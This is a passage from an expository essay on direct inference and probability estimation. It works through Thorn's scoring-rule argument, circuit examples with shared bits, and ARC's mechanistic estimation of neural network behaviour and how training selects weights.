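A small margin of error can also be too wide for rare failures. An estimate of zero is within 0.001 of a failure rate of one in a million, but the two rates have very different consequences. In their study of rare events, Wu and colleagues address this by measuring errors relative to the true probability. But they still average these errors over networks, and the 205 random networks they used would almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million exception. Even if the method failed badly on 1% of networks, the five draws of the weights in their main comparison with sampling would include none of those networks about 95% of the time.

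### Thorn's argument from accuracy

Thorn also uses averaging to defend the rule that we should prefer the narrowest class with a known rate. He imagines that we assign each person in a population a probability of having some feature and are then scored for accuracy. A common penalty is the square of the difference between the probability and the truth value, which is 1 if the person has the feature and 0 if not.

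Suppose the rate in a group is r and we give everyone in it the probability s. The average penalty is

r(1−s)² + (1−r)s² = r(1−r) + (s−r)².

The first term on the right does not depend on s, and the second is smallest when s equals r. The best single probability for a group is therefore its actual rate, whatever the size of the group.

If we give all 10,000 couriers the drivers' general rate of 7%, the total penalty is 1,081. If we give them their own rate of 12%, it is 1,056. The improvement is small because we still can't tell which couriers will have an accident. The more specific rate is also better only on average. It gives a slightly worse score for the 8,800 couriers (88%) who have no accident, and the gain comes entirely from the other 1,200.

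Thorn proves the general result for all "proper" scoring rules, those under which people expect to do best by stating the probabilities they actually believe. He compares only policies that give the same probability to any two people whom the available information does not distinguish. Without this restriction, a policy that happened to guess every accident correctly would score best. Thorn also considers the objection that some people matter more than others. He replies that any trait we could use to recognize those people defines a narrower group, and the result applies to that group too.

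The same reasoning favors known rates over indifference between categories. If a group has one small, eight medium and one large member, indifference between the three categories gives each member a one-third chance of being large. The average penalty is 0.144, compared with 0.09 if we use the actual rate of 10%.

Thorn acknowledges that the argument depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the plain difference instead of its square, giving every courier a probability of 0 does better (an average penalty of 0.12) than giving each one 12% (about 0.21). Such a rule rewards false certainty, which is a good reason to reject it, but someone who accepts it will not find the theorem persuasive.

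A more serious limit is that the basic theorem assumes we know the rates. It supports using 12% for couriers, but it doesn't cover the boyfriends of Marthas, whose rate we don't know. Thorn extends the theorem to expected rates, which he obtains from the averaging identity. The policy then maximizes our expected accuracy, and Thorn notes that the force of this result depends on whether our expectations are correct. For an unmeasured class, the argument therefore still relies on giving equal weight to subsets of the same size. It gives independent support to subproperty defeat, but much less to the original estimate of 7%.

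### A circuit with a shared bit

A small circuit shows how an estimate can be right on average over many cases and wrong in each of them. The circuit has three random input bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The condition "x₁ or x₂" holds if at least one of the two bits is 1, which has probability 3/4. The condition "x₂ or x₃" also has probability 3/4. If we presume the two conditions are independent, we estimate the probability that both hold as 9/16.

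The true probability is 5/8, because the conditions share x₂.

| Value of x₂ | "x₁ or x₂" | "x₂ or x₃" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Either | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/8 |

By direct inference, we would expect "x₂ or x₃" to hold in 3/4 of the cases where "x₁ or x₂" holds, the same share as among all cases. The actual share is 5/6.

The shared bit is a defeater for the estimate of 9/16, and it also leads to a better one. Once we fix x₂, the two conditions are independent, so we can multiply within each row and average the results. Pollock's function Y treats Bernard's two medical tests the same way, with the disease in place of x₂. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano and colleagues quote the same advice from the mathematician Terence Tao, who recommended in 2012 that we treat events with a known source of correlation as independent relative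 to that source. They credit Tao for the default itself and do not cite Pollock, so the resemblance between the methods does not show influence.

If we learn only that the conditions share a bit, we have a reason to distrust the default estimate of 9/16 but no reason to raise it. If the second condition were "not x₂, or x₃", it would still have probability 3/4, but both conditions would hold with probability 1/2 instead of 5/8. If the shared bit is equally likely to appear in the second condition as x₂ or as "not x₂", the average of 5/8 and 1/2 is 9/16, so the default estimate is right on average over the two circuits even though it is wrong for each of them.

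We can also compare the circuit with all conditions of the same probability. The condition "x₁ or x₂" holds for six of the eight inputs, and there are 28 ways to choose six inputs for a second condition. Both conditions hold for four inputs in 15 of these choices, for five inputs in 12, and for all six in one. On average, both hold for 4.5 of the eight inputs, or 9/16, although no single choice gives that value.

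With more bits, nearly all choices give an overlap close to 9/16. With 100 bits, nearly all conditions with probability 3/4 overlap with "x₁ or x₂" on a share of inputs within 10⁻¹⁵ of 9/16. But the overlap for "x₂ or x₃" is still 5/8, because that condition doesn't depend on the added bits. Conditions that we can describe in three words are extremely rare among conditions on 100 bits, so we can infer little about them from the fact that nearly all conditions have an overlap close to 9/16.

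The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds to such exceptions by searching for the structure behind them. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a circuit whose eight inputs feed two halves, and whose final gate outputs TRUE if either half does. The default estimate of the probability of TRUE is 0.75. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern that makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the estimate to 0.78125. One half also has an AND gate wherever the other has an OR gate. Together, these patterns make the halves always give opposite outputs, so the circuit always outputs TRUE and the estimate rises to 1.

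Each step improved the estimate here, but correct information can also make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum A + B + C in which each term is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The default estimate is 0. If we learn that A is 1, we should raise the estimate to 1. But in a quarter of cases B and C are both −1, so the sum is −1 and the new estimate is further from the truth than the old one. Knowing A still lowers the mean squared error from 3 to 2. Taking account of defeaters likewise improves estimates only on average.

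### A hundred checked inputs

Sampling, like Williams's argument for induction, goes from a subclass to the class, while direct inference goes from the class to a subclass. The difference shows in ARC's example, where 100 checked inputs all give 1. Sampling extends this result to all inputs, while the mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 known outputs and leaves the rest at its default of 0. There are 1,024 ten-bit inputs, so its estimate for them is 100/1,024, or about 10%. For 100-bit inputs, its estimate is practically 0.

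The survey of 50 boyfriends of Marthas works the same way if we weight all 200-member subsets containing these men equally. The 20 accidents in the survey raise the expected rate for the whole group only to about 15%, whereas an ordinary survey estimate would be 40%. In both examples, checking a member changes only that member's contribution to the estimate.

Pollock can use the survey instead, but ARC deliberately excludes the step from checked to unchecked inputs. Christiano and colleagues object that the samples do not show why the output is 1, since a circuit scrambled beyond recognition would give the same samples. Sampling is still reliable. If the network gave 1 on 97% of inputs or fewer, the probability of getting 100 ones in a row on randomly chosen inputs would be below 5%. Christiano and colleagues say of a similar case, with 1,000 samples, that the evidence is much more convincing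 than an estimate based on presumed independence, because we cannot have overlooked anything important.

The sample of 100 outputs therefore gives the best estimate for this network. It is also strong evidence that the default has missed some structure, which is useful to someone who wants an explanation. In Pollock's terms, the sample undercuts the estimate of 0, but ARC's estimator would need an explanation to replace that estimate.

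An unknown connection can mislead both kinds of inference. Christiano and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to defeasibility, the possibility that we have overlooked a reason to revise the estimate. For instance, presumed independence leads us to expect about one pair of primes that differ by two between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which is a moderate surprise due to chance. The same method gives a probability of 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but there is none. The estimate overlooks a connection between the possible solutions, since every large solution would have to come from a smaller one.

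The share of exceptions in a nearly-all result and the mean squared error in an on-average result both measure chance. Neither accounts for the possibility that the case we are considering has a structure we have not noticed.

### What varies, and how the case was chosen

To apply any of these results to a particular case, we need to know what varies from case to case.

| Result | What varies | What holds |
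|---|---|---|
| Principle of agreement | The subset of B | Nearly all large subsets are close to p |
| Averaging identity | The subset, at a fixed size | The average proportion is exactly p |
| Thorn's accuracy theorem | The individual | The group's own rate gives the best total score |
| Theorem of Wu and colleagues | The network's weights | The mean squared error is small |
| ARC's matching sampling principle (a conjecture) | The context | The mean squared error is at most that of sampling |
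| Sampling | The inputs drawn | The mean squared error is small for every network |

Unlike the other methods, sampling lets us draw new inputs if we suspect that the first ones were unusual. We can't redraw the boyfriends of Marthas, and a mechanistic estimate for a fixed network comes out the same every time, so repeating the calculation won't reveal whether the network is one of the exceptions.

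ARC averages over contexts because it thinks a guarantee for every context would be too much to require. A context could be a program for the network to run. The estimator would then have to predict the behavior of even the most difficult program without any explanation of it, since the explanation has to be the same for all contexts.

An average over random cases is also a poor guide to a case that someone has selected. Suppose we form 1,000 groups of 200 drivers at random. The groups' accident rates will average close to 7%, but the highest will probably be about 13%. If an insurer shows us only the group with the highest rate, we shouldn't use the average over all groups to estimate that group's rate. Learning how the insurer chose the group is a defeater for that estimate, even if we learn nothing else about the drivers.

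Training selects weights in a similar way, because it keeps changing them until the network scores well. ARC considers an extreme case where a training program tries many random sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually far from what you would predict from the network's structure. Weights that take up 100 bits allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible networks. If their outputs are otherwise random, the most extreme average will be about 11.5 standard deviations from the usual value, and its squared error will be about 130 times the usual one.

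No structural explanation can account for such a network's average, because that average is a matter of luck and selection. ARC would let the process that monitors training report that the network is unlucky, and let the estimator accept the report without checking it. ARC thinks checking would multiply the estimator's computing time by about the number of digits in the weights, which would be far too slow for a large network.

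The circuit that always outputs TRUE shows how to tell whether selection is enough to explain a pattern. Its pattern fixes 23 yes-or-no features, so a circuit of that shape with randomly chosen gates would have it about once in 2²³ (roughly eight million) tries. The pattern would be no surprise if someone had searched through eight million random circuits for one that always outputs TRUE, but if they had looked at only 100, we should suspect that they built it deliberately. The designer did build it deliberately, by choosing one half at random and making the other half its opposite.

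For trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a part that training has selected and a part that is still random. ARC describes one way this could be done, by finding a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This resembles looking for a narrower class in which an unusual case is typical, as the couriers with a girlfriend named Martha are unusual among drivers but may be typical among couriers. ARC does not think the idea works as it stands, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The structure that matters would then be in the scrambled result, and a simple description of that result might not yield one of the weights.
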